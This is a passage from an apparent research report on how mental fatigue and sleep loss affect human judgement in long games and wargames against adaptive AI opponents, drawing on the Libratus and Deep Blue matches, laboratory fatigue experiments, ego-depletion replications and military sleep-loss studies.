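To separate changes in the humans' play from the machine's improvement, researchers can save a copy of the machine on the first day and have the humans play it at intervals. Suppose the humans break even on day one, but on day fifteen they lose 20 big blinds per 100 hands to the current version and 5 to the saved copy. Leaving luck aside, changes in their own play account for 5 of the 20, and the machine's changes for the other 15. The players shouldn't know which version they are facing, or they may try harder against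 one of them.

Results against the frozen copy don't separate fatigue from learning, because by day fifteen the players may know its weaknesses well enough to beat it while exhausted. Another session after a few nights of proper sleep would help separate the two, since the players would keep most of what they had learned and lose most of the fatigue.

In poker, this control also requires many hands because luck makes the results noisy. Based on the estimate of luck above, detecting a drop of 10 big blinds per 100 hands at two standard errors would take about 150,000 hands at each of the two times, more than the entire Libratus match. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a technique called AIVAT that reduces this noise, so fewer hands would be needed.

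Another way is to score each decision against a fixed standard of best play. Suppose a strong reference program estimates that folding is worth 0, calling is worth 2 big blinds and raising is worth 3. A player who calls has given up 1 big blind, whatever card comes next. An analyst could average these losses for each hour to see whether they grow. This removes most of the luck and makes changes in the opponent matter less, as long as the reference program stays the same.

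However, this method can miss errors in games with hidden information, where, as Brown and Sandholm explain, the value of an action depends on how often a player takes it. A single bluff may be good even though bluffing every time is terrible, so the analyst also has to check how often a player takes each action over many hands. The decisions must also be comparable. Sandholm said that the professionals became more aggressive early in each hand, probably to avoid the late rounds where Libratus was strongest. By the end, they were therefore facing a different mix of decisions, and a higher average loss could reflect harder decisions.

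The organisers don't appear to have used either method to track the human players. People running a military wargame could easily save a frozen copy of the AI opponent, but they would struggle to find a reference program that experts trusted to identify the best decision.

### Kasparov's trouble with Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997 after only six games in nine days. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) follows the match game by game and gives much less weight to hours of play than to what Kasparov believed about the machine.

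Kasparov won the first game comfortably. In the second, Deep Blue outplayed him and he resigned, but the final position was a draw. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, reports that the Deep Blue team later gave the machine the saving move, and after several minutes it confirmed the draw. Kasparov could not see how a computer could find one of that game's subtle moves and then miss an "easy" draw, and he suggested that humans had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat's simpler explanation is that Deep Blue could search far enough to reach the consequences of the subtle move, on which it spent about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, but not quite far enough to reach the draw. Kasparov was judging the machine as he would judge a person, who would normally see the easier idea if they could find the harder one.

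Kasparov wrote afterwards that the second game "left a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating fully in later games. He drew the next three, missing at least one win in the fourth game. Two days off before the fifth game didn't restore his energy, according to Schaeffer and Plaat. In the sixth game, he made a well-known opening mistake on move seven and resigned in under an hour.

Fatigue may have contributed to Kasparov's defeat. The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* quotes a passage from his memoir in which he describes himself after the match as exhausted, shocked and bitter. But observers may have read too much into his face, since he reached promising positions in all three drawn games. The decisive blunder also came early in a short game, soon after a rest, which makes it hard to blame on time on task. Limiting his hours would not have corrected his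 misunderstanding of how Deep Blue worked.

### Do machines keep the pressure on for longer?

*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 games between top chess programs. The researchers treated each position as a network, with links wherever a piece attacks another, defends one or controls a contested square. They measured tension by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table showing which points are linked. This number grows as the links become denser. Three points linked in a chain give about 1.41, and linking the two ends raises it to 2.

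Tension peaked higher in human games than in the programs' games, mostly in positions that came from memorised openings. The humans then exchanged pieces and simplified sooner than the programs did. Among humans, stronger players and those with more time on the clock sustained more total tension over a game.

The study doesn't show that an AI opponent wears people down by keeping the position unsettled. No human in it played a machine, and Cerioli and colleagues didn't measure fatigue. They counted moves rather than hours, and even fresh humans may simplify because they can't calculate everything or are happy with a draw. Higher tension doesn't mean better play either, since games of random moves scored higher than both groups.

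There is some reason to expect the opposite in games between humans and programs. Cerioli and colleagues note that the weaker player limits how complex a game becomes, and in their simulations a wider gap in skill reduced tension. A human facing a much stronger program might therefore play a simpler game and lose sooner. Researchers could test this fairly easily by applying the same measure to such games and also measuring the humans' effort.

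### How far these games resemble command

Poker is closer to command than chess is, because players hide information and bluff. The human team in the Libratus match also pooled its findings each evening and had to decide whether its opponent had really changed. It is therefore reasonable to expect that officers, too, will misread an adaptive opponent and give up sleep to study it.

The size of the losses is much less likely to carry over to military command. Every poker hand began with the same number of chips, so a mistake in one hand didn't leave the player with fewer chips for the next. A commander who loses a ship has to fight the rest of the campaign without it. Fatigue could therefore do more damage in command than in poker, because early errors make later decisions harder. But a staff can share the work and sleep in shifts, whereas each professional had to play all of his own hands.

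The players also got a score after each of thousands of hands and could learn from it. A command decision may take hours to prepare, its result may come days later, and even then people may disagree about whether the decision was right. In Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans*, Bowling says the interesting problems begin when we don't even know the rules. Officers often work without knowing them, and a tired officer may take longer than a tired poker player to find out that a plan is failing.

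## What do hours of continuous decisions do to judgement?

The matches against Libratus and Deep Blue can't isolate the effect of fatigue, because the players' mood, their luck and the machines also changed during the matches. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by removing the opponent and tiring people on purpose. Most last between half an hour and six hours, and the participants have usually slept normally, so the results apply more to the first afternoon of a wargame than to its second night.

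### Holding on to a plan that has stopped working

*Mental fatigue and the control of cognitive processes* (2003), by Dimitri van der Linden and colleagues, reports the card-sorting experiment mentioned earlier, which is the most directly relevant to adaptive opponents. One group worked on demanding mental tasks for two hours and a comparison group did not. Both then took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people match cards by colour, shape or number and learn only whether each match is right. Once a person had found the rule, it changed without warning, and the tired group more often kept sorting by the old one.

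The tired group also spent longer planning in the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people rearrange coloured balls on pegs to match a target in as few moves as possible. But they did as well as the others on a simple memory task. This suggests that two hours of work had not dulled them generally or made them stop trying, though the memory task may have been too easy to show either effect. In *Mental fatigue and goal-oriented behaviour*, van der Linden (2004) argues that fatigue weakens the influence of conscious goals and rules on what people do.

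Tired people also seem to learn less from their mistakes. Lorist, Boksem and Ridderinkhof found in *Impaired cognitive control and reduced cingulate activity during mental fatigue* that after two hours of demanding work, people monitored their own performance less well and did not adjust adequately after errors. Hinss and colleagues describe another experiment in which tired people explored a complex computer interface less systematically than people who had only waited. Someone who overlooks errors and explores less has fewer chances to discover that the situation has changed.

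The evidence on switching between tasks is less consistent. In one two-hour experiment that Hinss and colleagues review, 33 people became slower and less accurate, and the gap between switching to a new rule and repeating the old one grew. In another, fatigue impaired overall performance but didn't make switching harder. People switched faster when they had time to prepare, and in some experiments an explicit cue also helped. An adaptive opponent changes its play without a cue and may not leave time to prepare.

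Perseveration seems likely to do more harm against an adaptive opponent than against a scripted one, though nobody has tested this. Suppose the opponent changes its play every 20 turns, so that a different plan becomes best, and a rested player takes 2 turns to notice while a tired player takes 4. The rested player then spends 10% of the game on the wrong plan and the tired player 20%. If the opponent changes every 5 turns, the figures are 40% and 80%. Against a scripted opponent that one plan always beats, being slow to change plans does no harm once the player has found that plan. A player who holds on to old plans is also easier to predict, which helps an opponent that models the player's habits.

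Card sorting probably exaggerates the problem in one respect. Its feedback is immediate and always correct, so sticking with the old rule is always a mistake. In a wargame, a good plan can fail through bad luck, and dropping it after one failure may be a worse mistake than keeping it. A tired officer who seems to be perseverating will therefore sometimes be right to keep the plan.

### Slower decisions or more mistakes

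Tired people speed up in some experiments and slow down in others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro Patterns Prior to Error Responses in Long-Lasting Working Memory Task*, had male students watch a stream of digits for 100 minutes and judge whether each one matched the digit two places earlier. Between the first ten minutes and the last ten, the error rate rose from 12.7% to 18.4%, while the response time for correct answers fell from 626 to 537 milliseconds. The students hardly ever failed to respond, so nearly all the extra errors were wrong answers.

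Practice could explain the faster responses but not the additional mistakes. But the study had no rested comparison group, so boredom or a wish to finish could have contributed. The analysis included only people who made more than 20 errors, so these error rates may be higher than usual.

Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, tested a task closer to military work. Twenty trained infantry soldiers fired live rounds on two days. On one day they first spent 49 minutes pressing a button for every digit except 3, and on the other they first watched a documentary about trains. Targets then popped up for 600 milliseconds at 25, 50 or 100 metres. The soldiers had to fire if white lines on the target formed a T, which happened 80% of the time, and hold fire otherwise.

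| | After documentary | After tiring task |
|---|---|---|
| Fired when they should have held fire | 32% | 48% |
| Failed to fire when they should have | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| Proportion of targets hit | 78% | 76% |
| Average response time | 795 ms | 792 ms |

Only the increase in wrongful shots was statistically significant, equivalent to a rise from roughly 15 to 23 in 48 opportunities. The soldiers' aim held up, so a marksmanship score based on hits alone would not have shown the problem. They also didn't rate the shooting as more demanding when they were tired.

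If a correct shot counts as a hit and a wrongful one as a false alarm, the group averages give a detection sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 after the documentary and 1.5 after the tiring task. Greater readiness to fire therefore can't explain the whole change. The soldiers may still have seen the targets just as clearly after the tiring task, because, as Head and colleagues explain, repeated firing can become a routine that people struggle to stop even when they know they shouldn't shoot the target.

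Soldiers who fired faster made more wrongful shots after the tiring task (a correlation of −0.62). The correlation was weaker after the documentary (−0.31) and not significant. Head and colleagues interpret this as tired soldiers trading accuracy for speed. That is plausible, but average speed didn't change, and with 20 soldiers the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. The tiring task and the shooting also both required holding back a habitual response, so two hours of writing orders might have done less damage.

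Basketball players showed a different pattern. Li, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Effects of mental fatigue on basketball decision-making and visual search behavior*, had 60 male students watch clips of professional games that stopped at a critical moment, then choose whether to pass, drive or shoot. Half had first done 600 trials of the Stroop task, in which they named the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. These students decided more slowly than the others. Their accuracy was also lower, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

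Novices accounted for most of the slowdown, taking 450 milliseconds longer when tired. Neither of the more skilled groups slowed significantly, which is mildly encouraging for experienced officers. However, each combination of skill and fatigue included only ten people, and the best players chose correctly 98% of the time, so differences in accuracy would have been hard to detect.

Li and colleagues point out that their task had no strict time limit, so tired people could take longer to protect their accuracy. The soldiers had to respond to a target that was visible for just over half a second. This difference can explain much of the apparent conflict. A standard account of quick choices, the drift-diffusion model, shows how. A person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then responds. If evidence builds up at rate v and the distance between the two response thresholds is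 a, then, with the noise set to 1 and no initial preference,

probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

Suppose a rested person has v = 1 and a = 2, and fatigue reduces v to 0.7. The tired person can still choose how much evidence to demand:

| | Correct choices | Decision time (rested = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 88% | 1.0 |
| Tired, demands more evidence | 88% | 2.0 |
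| Tired, keeps the same pace | 79% | 1.0 |
| Tired, hurries | 76% | 0.8 |

The basketball novices resemble the second row, the soldiers the third and the students judging digits the fourth. None of these experiments fitted the model to its data, so these matches are an interpretation. The 30% reduction is an invented figure, but it illustrates how much longer decisions take when a tired person tries to stay accurate. For the same accuracy, decision time rises with 1/v², so a 30% slower build-up of evidence roughly doubles the time needed.

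If this account is right, players who can take as long as they like should slow down in the evening while their decisions stay fairly good. An analyst who looked only at the quality of their moves would conclude that they weren't tired. If the opponent sets the pace, the same players should make more mistakes, or run out of time and do nothing. If an opponent learned to press harder whenever a player slowed down, the player's caution would lead to errors, though no public source describes a military opponent that does this.

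The model describes choices that take a second or two. A commander comparing courses of action may need an hour, can ask for more information and has a staff to consult. The same trade-off probably applies, but we can't tell from these experiments how strongly.

Performance doesn't always decline. In *Mental fatigue does not affect static balance*, young adults felt tired after a demanding version of the Stroop task, but did no worse on it as time passed. That paper cites two similar studies that found no decline over 90 minutes, and notes that performance falls more often when the work is monotonous and unchallenging. A hard wargame against an interesting opponent is varied and challenging, so officers may keep playing well long after they begin to feel tired.

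Average reaction time can also hide a more serious decline in performance. *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (2022) cites an experiment in which reaction time increased by only 5.2% after three hours, while missed signals increased by 71%.

### Do tired people become cautious or reckless?

In *Effects of mental fatigue on risk preference and feedback processing*, Jia, Lin and Wang (2022) had 20 students work for an hour on a demanding letter task and then make 192 bets. Another 20 students made the bets without doing the task. For each bet, the students chose whether to stake a small amount or five times as much. The tired students chose the larger bet 44% of the time, against 50% for the others, and took almost exactly as long to decide. Their brain responses to the results were also weaker on a measure associated with how much attention people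 give to an event.

This is thin evidence that fatigue makes people cautious. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the comparison group had no hour-long task, so boredom could have caused the difference. Jia and colleagues also cite research in which tired people were more willing to take risks. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, used a better comparison group, which watched relaxing videos while the others worked for 60 to 90 minutes. They found that fatigue made people's economic preferences less stable.

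A much longer experiment suggests that tired people avoid effort and delay rather than risk. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) kept 40 people at work for six and a quarter hours. Twenty-four did hard versions of two tasks and sixteen did easy versions. In one task, participants classified letters using two rules, switching between them 12 times in every 24 letters in the hard version and once in the easy version. In the other, they compared each letter with the one three places back in the hard version and with the one just before it in the easy version.

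After each block of 24 letters, everyone made four choices between a small reward and €50. Choosing the €50 meant a longer wait, more mental work, half an hour of cycling or a lower chance of winning. The researchers had adjusted the small rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time. By evening, the hard-task group had shifted towards options that meant less waiting and less effort. Their choices did not shift when the €50 came with a lower chance of winning, and the easy-task group did not shift at all.

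To check that people weren't simply choosing carelessly, Wiehler and colleagues used a model of this form:

probability of the cheap option = 1 / (1 + e^−[β(V_cheap − V_costly) + b])

V is how much each option is worth to that person, β is how consistently they follow those values, and b is a bias towards the less demanding option. When the two options are worth the same, careless choosing lowers β but leaves the probability of picking the less demanding one at 50%, while a bias of 0.4 raises it to 60%. In the experiment, only b changed differently in the two groups.

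Both groups' accuracy on the letter tasks stayed above 80% all day, and their ratings of tiredness rose by similar amounts, so neither measure would have identified the group whose choices had changed. An officer in the same state might still answer factual questions correctly but prefer whichever plan needs the least further staff work or seems likely to produce a result soonest. That plan could be safe or reckless. However, choosing between a bank transfer today and a larger one later is very different from choosing a plan of attack, and nobody appears to have repeated this test with commanders.

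### Why hard thinking is tiring

**Depleted resources.** The oldest of the main explanations is that self-control uses up a limited supply of energy, such as glucose in the blood. Wiehler and colleagues object that the brain's total energy use hardly changes with what a person is thinking about. The theory also doesn't explain why hours of looking at things wouldn't use up the same supply. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, defend a more modest version, in which the brain limits its activity to save energy well before the supply runs out. They suggest the reserve is glycogen, a stored form of glucose, in cells that support neurons.

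One theory is that fatigue signals **rising opportunity cost**, meaning that something else would now be a better use of one's time. The best evidence is that exhausted people often improve when the reward goes up, which suggests that they can still do the task. But it is unclear why people need to feel tired, since they could simply change activity when a better one comes along. In burnout and depression, fatigue also stops people from enjoying the alternatives it should steer them towards.

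**Metabolic change.** Wiehler and colleagues propose that demanding mental work releases glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, faster than the brain can clear it from the lateral prefrontal cortex. This region at the front of the brain helps override habits and switch between rules. Too much glutamate outside the cells can disrupt signalling, so the brain makes the region harder to activate. People then avoid options that need effort or patience unless the reward is large enough.

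Brain scans gave this proposal partial support. By the end of the day, the hard-task group had more glutamate than the easy-task group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but not in a visual region. However, this was mainly because glutamate fell in the easy-task group, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that getting used to the scanner had raised everyone's levels in the morning. In the hard-task group, glutamate and a related chemical moved more freely as the day went on, and people with larger increases in this measure tended to show larger shifts in choice (r = 0.43). Neither result shows that glutamate caused the shift. Glutamate may also be more than a waste product of effort. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* reports that, in a nearby region, people with intermediate levels made the most mental effort.

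Offering larger rewards can't easily distinguish the second explanation from the third, because a large enough reward should improve performance under both. Long, dull, easy work is a better test. If fatigue were only a sense of missing out on something better, six hours of comparing each letter with the previous one should have produced plenty of that feeling. The easy-task group did feel tired, but their choices hardly changed. That counts against this feeling as the whole explanation, though it doesn't establish the chemical one.

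For an exercise director, the main difference between the theories is how much motivation can offset fatigue. If fatigue is mainly a judgement about what is worth doing, officers may perform better in a real operation they care about than in a training game. If it reflects physical strain that builds up, motivation may only mask it for a while.

### Ego depletion and the hungry judges

The resource theory became famous as ego depletion, the claim that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. A typical experiment gives people a short task that requires self-control, then measures their self-control on a different one. Large replications have found little or no effect:

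| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04, not significant |
| 2020 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10, significant |
| 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06, not significant |

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At d = 0.06, a randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

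Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, two leading proponents of the theory, objected that *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) used a task with little history in this research. Discover's *the end of ego depletion theory* replied that the two would probably not have questioned the task if the results had been positive. Vohs then led the largest test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), in which each laboratory used one of two procedures. Its data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of the size the researchers had specified in advance. The one positive result, from *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), rose only to d = 0.16, a small effect, after the researchers removed people who may have been answering at random.

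These failures rule out a large effect from a few minutes of self-control, so one difficult conversation before a wargame probably won't ruin an officer's next decision. The failures are much weaker evidence about the effect of six hours of work. The 2021 project found some sign of a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, but the analysis was exploratory, and such findings often fail to replicate.

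The "hungry judges" study seemed to show a much larger effect in real decisions. In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. Jia and colleagues cite the study as evidence that tired decision-makers become conservative.

Critics soon pointed out that the cases didn't come in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who succeeded less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner later showed by simulation that sensible scheduling could produce part of the drop. Favourable rulings took longer, so a board that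 avoided starting a long case just before a break would end its sessions with more refusals.

The boards may have become somewhat harsher as they tired, but the fall to nearly zero is poor evidence of how large that effect was. Wargame records have the same problem as the Libratus match, since decisions late in the day may simply be harder.

### What breaks and changes of task restore

Little direct evidence shows how long a break needs to be. The editorial *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* describes an experiment in which people did a demanding memory task for 32 minutes. Their brain activity and their performance when pointing at targets suggested that they remained mentally fatigued for 20 minutes after they stopped. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* cites a study in which brain activity took several minutes to return towards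 its earlier pattern, and longer after a harder task.

On these figures, a five-minute coffee break after a long, difficult turn looks too short for full recovery. But the figures come from pointing at targets, which is a different task from command, and nobody seems to have measured how recovery time grows when the work lasts eight hours instead of half an hour.

Participants in Wiehler and colleagues' study had a ten-minute break in which they ate a sandwich and fruit. The hard-task group still preferred easy options more strongly at the end of the day than in the morning, so the break didn't return them to their morning state. It may have slowed the change, but there was no group without a break to compare against.

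Participants also switched between the two letter tasks during each session, but this didn't prevent the shift either. This qualifies the advice from Rabat and colleagues that a change of task can reverse mental fatigue. Both letter tasks required people to keep updating what they held in mind or to switch rules, so moving between them offered little relief. An officer who leaves the wargame to rewrite tomorrow's plan may likewise get no rest from the kind of thinking that caused the fatigue. Half an hour of routine checks or a walk seems more likely to help, though the experiments don't compare these options.

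The evidence that natural surroundings help people recover from mental fatigue is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Operational drift*, a 2026 opinion paper, cites a meta-analysis in which only 29% of studies on the subject had deliberately tired people first. Some of the others used tasks of five to ten minutes, which may have bored people without fatiguing them. A study can't show that nature restores people if they weren't tired to begin with. Two influential experiments have also failed to replicate.

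People who don't get breaks may take them anyway. During the 49-minute button-pressing task, the soldiers missed 10% of the digits that needed a response in the first quarter and 19% in the last. Head and colleagues think the soldiers were probably taking more and more brief rests to ease their fatigue. An officer who rests in this way may miss the one report that shows the enemy has changed its plan.

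## What happens to planning and command when sleep is lost over several days?

Breaks and changes of task do less for people who have missed a night's sleep, and the abilities they lose include some that an adaptive opponent tests hardest. The clearest evidence comes from a business game used in *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999), by the sleep researchers Yvonne Harrison and James Horne. Ten healthy, trained and highly motivated people completed two 36-hour trials, one with a night's sleep and one without. They promoted an imaginary product in one-hour sessions, seeing the results of their last decisions at the start of each session before making new ones. The market gradually filled up, so players needed new ideas to stay in business.

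After 32 to 36 hours awake, players in a market game kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier, failed to come up with new ones, and ended up insolvent or close to it. When they had slept, they played well throughout. Yet sleep loss did not affect their scores on a half-hour critical reasoning test that required them to absorb a lot of complicated written material. They could apparently still understand the information about the market but couldn't use it to change their plans. In *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, a review of the wider research, Harrison and Horne (2000) add that the sleepless players put more effort into parts of the game that had little or no effect on the outcome.

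This is among the closest laboratory parallels to a long game against an adaptive opponent. Each decision affected the next situation, early success was a poor guide to later success, and the players had to work out for themselves that a plan had stopped working. But a crowded market doesn't adapt to exploit a player's habits, as some AI opponents can. The sample was also small, with only ten players, and they worked alone. Because the game got harder as it went on, 32 hours shouldn't be treated as a general limit. The collapse might come later in an easier game or sooner against a strong opponent.

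Later research supports the main finding with a task other than the business game. In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Whitney, Hinson and colleagues had people learn from feedback how to respond to numbers, then reversed the rule without warning. Of the 26 adults, 13 stayed awake for 62 hours, according to Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. The university's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters* reports that rested people noticed the switch within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived group struggled to use the feedback however much they wanted to get it right.

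Losing some sleep each night may have a similar effect. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* reports that people on restricted sleep pursued immediate rewards and made less use of the longer history of results. A wargame with 20-hour days, like the Naval War College's, is more likely to shorten players' sleep each night than to keep them awake all night.

*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014. Sixteen found worse decisions after sleep loss, and six found no significant effect. Three of those six were about economic choices, such as whether to wait for a larger reward. Two studies found that several nights of partial sleep did more damage than one night with none, but another found that losing only an hour a night made no difference.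 Most of the 25 used gambling or similar tasks, so this count is a poor guide to how often a sleepless staff would choose a bad plan.

### Sleepless duty officers and artillery teams

Angus and Heslegrave (1985), in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*, tested something closer to staff work. Twelve female students played duty officers in a simulated brigade command post for 54 hours, with breaks of 5 to 20 minutes. Each worked alone, reading messages about a battle, answering questions on them, filing summaries and moving pins on a map. Short tests were mixed in with this work. The students' performance, as a percentage of where it started, fell as follows:

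| Test | After one night | After two nights |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the right one of four keys | 76% | 43% |
| Encoding and decoding map references | 72% | 41% |
| Detecting slightly shorter tones | 66% | 38% |
| Judging whether short statements were true | 57% | 26% |

Except on the tone test, these figures are the number of correct answers in a fixed time. The students worked at their own pace and mostly got slower without making many more mistakes. This may explain why their reasoning scores fell so far while Harrison and Horne's players showed no loss on a reasoning test. Sleep loss seems to slow reasoning well before it makes the conclusions wrong. The students also had to work almost continuously, which probably lowered their scores further. In two earlier and less demanding studies, people still scored about 90% of their normal level on a similar key-pressing test after one night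 of sleep loss.

Short breaks made the students feel better on the second day but hardly helped on the second night. So an exercise director who has seen a break revive a staff can't count on another one working twelve hours later.

Real soldiers working as a team kept up their performance better, though not on every task. In *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat* (1981), Banderet, Stokes and colleagues tested four five-man teams from the US 82nd Airborne Division. The teams handled fire direction, turning requests for artillery fire into settings for the guns. Some requests were for new targets and needed an immediate answer. Others were for targets the team should have prepared in advance, so that the guns could fire within seconds.

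The researchers told two teams that the session might last 86 hours. One quit after 48 hours and the other after 45. (Harrison and Horne's review mentions up to 80 hours of continuous work, but no team got that far.) The other two teams each worked two 38-hour sessions with 34 hours of rest between them and finished both without serious deterioration, even though one lost a man early in the second session.

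In the two teams that quit, work that nobody was asking for suffered first. Each team was supposed to update its prepared targets with new weather corrections, a one-man job that brought no feedback. One team rarely did it and the other stopped almost at once. Preparation of new targets declined next. Banderet and colleagues scored it from 0% (no requests processed) to 100% (every request processed instantly). One team's score fell from 77% to 33%, mostly in its last six hours. The other's fell from 77% to 42% over 42 hours and then to 18% in the last three.

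Accuracy on urgent new targets generally held up well to the end, but three of the four teams became more than 35% slower at making routine adjustments to them. The team that lasted 48 hours made more very large errors after the first day, including several that would have endangered friendly troops.

The neglected preparation then caused new mistakes. When the team was called to fire on a target it hadn't prepared, the men had to do the calculations on the spot, and they often left out correction factors to save time. A command staff might decline in the same way. It could respond correctly to every enemy move for a day and a half while it gradually stopped thinking about the next one, and an observer who checked only the responses would miss the decline.

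Sleep loss doesn't explain all of this. The men dropped the weather updates too early for exhaustion to be the reason, and the two teams that quit were less skilled from the start. Those teams also expected to work for 86 hours. By hour 36 they had left 21% and 30% of their target preparation undone, compared with 4% and 12% in the teams that expected to stop at around 38 hours. Banderet and colleagues suspect that expecting such a long session hurt performance early on, though they can't rule out differences in training. If they are right, officers who don't know when a game will end may start saving effort on the first day.

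Harrison and Horne describe British army exercises in which sleepless patrols became less willing to plan ahead, and a few junior officers stopped leading and concentrated on their own survival. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a whole command team during several days of sleep loss, so the best evidence on teams is more than forty years old and comes from men who did their calculations by hand.

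### Hours awake and the body clock

Two processes largely determine how sleepy a person is. Pressure to sleep builds up with every hour awake and falls during sleep. The body clock separately raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours, with a low point in the early morning. Fatigue models add the two together. A much simplified version for someone who wakes at 7 am would be

predicted effectiveness = 100 − hours awake + 8 × cos(2π × (clock time − 17) / 24)

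where clock time is in hours and the body clock peaks at 17:00. The figures of one point per hour and eight points for the clock are invented, but the pattern they produce is realistic:

| Time | Hours awake | Body clock | Predicted effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pm, day 1 | 10 | +8 | 98 |
| 5 am, first night | 22 | −8 | 70 |
| 5 pm, day 2 | 34 | +8 | 74 |
| 5 am, second night | 46 | −8 | 46 |

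Effectiveness falls in steps. The officer does slightly better on the second afternoon than twelve hours earlier, despite having been awake longer, because the body clock temporarily offsets the sleep debt. Effectiveness then falls again during the second night. Angus and Heslegrave found this pattern in their students, who got much worse in the early hours of each night and levelled off during the day in between. Both artillery teams that quit did so between 4 and 7 am, and Banderet and colleagues think the body clock contributed to the decision. A commander who feels better on the second afternoon is therefore poorly placed to judge whether to carry on through another night.

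Wargames usually treat people as if they were always fresh, but the US Air Force has tried adding a fatigue model to one. In *COMBAT-AFRL/711*, Morris, Stevens and colleagues (2024) connected a digital gameboard to SAFTE, which predicts a person's effectiveness from 0 to 100% using sleep history, hours awake and the body clock. Someone who scores 70% is as impaired in some mental abilities as someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%.

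The software calculates each simulated pilot's lowest score from two and a half hours before a mission to two hours after it. If that score is above 78%, the mission goes ahead. Between 70% and 78%, the software flags the mission, which then launches with a probability that the user sets. Below 70%, the software cancels the mission unless someone overrules the decision.

Morris and colleagues tested a fatigue model on a fictional campaign over Madagascar in which every mission had originally flown as planned. The model flagged 25% of missions for mild fatigue. These included about a quarter of the refuelling missions, and half of all bomber missions depended on the affected refuelling points. Fatigue in one crew could therefore disrupt another crew's mission, a risk that a planner might easily overlook.

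Those percentages describe an invented schedule rather than real pilots. The software also couldn't model missions longer than 24 hours and counted them as mildly fatiguing, although they are presumably among the most fatiguing. More importantly for a long wargame, it models fatigue in the simulated pilots but not in the players. Organisers could apply the same kind of model to the players' sleep records, but Rabat and colleagues say that such models work better for planning for groups than for predicting how one person will perform. A general score also wouldn't show that an officer has stopped revising a plan.

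### Does an absorbing game protect people?

A common objection is that most sleep research uses dull tasks. On this view, tired people do badly at pressing a button for half an hour because they have no reason to try, whereas an officer in a gripping fight will make the extra effort. Good evidence supports part of this. Harrison and Horne's review describes studies in which money or feedback on results removed the effect of sleep loss on boring tasks. Horne (1988) reported that sleep loss had little effect on absorbing tests, including reading comprehension and IQ tests, until the second night.

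In research from 1964, naval personnel played two naval battle games after long periods without sleep. They were as good as ever at the first, which involved tracking and intercepting a target. After 30 hours awake, they did much worse at the second, which required them to plan ahead and weigh the costs and benefits of each action. The original researcher thought the players had found the second game less interesting, but Harrison and Horne point out that it also demanded much more planning. Because the games differed in both respects, comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

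The same review describes a more informative gambling experiment. Players chose cards from four packs, some of which offered large rewards but lost money overall. Rested players learned to avoid those packs. Sleepless players kept returning to them despite heavy losses, even after the researchers changed the packs partway through. Their choices weren't random, as they might have been if the players had stopped caring.

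Motivation therefore seems to protect well-practised, rule-based work through the first night and much of the next day. It does much less to protect the ability to abandon a failing plan, which broke down within 36 hours in highly motivated people. Soldiers may not show this decline in every task. *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance*, which tested special operations soldiers and support specialists, did not confirm the expected effect of sleep deprivation.

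Sleep loss can also weaken motivation. In a 1975 experiment that Harrison and Horne describe, people worked on number puzzles, a few of which had no solution. After a sleepless night, those who knew that some were unsolvable spent less time on the task and attempted fewer puzzles, including easy ones, than those who didn't know. When they had slept, knowing made no such difference. An officer who believes the AI opponent is unbeatable may likewise give up sooner after a night awake.

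### Naps, stimulants and watch schedules

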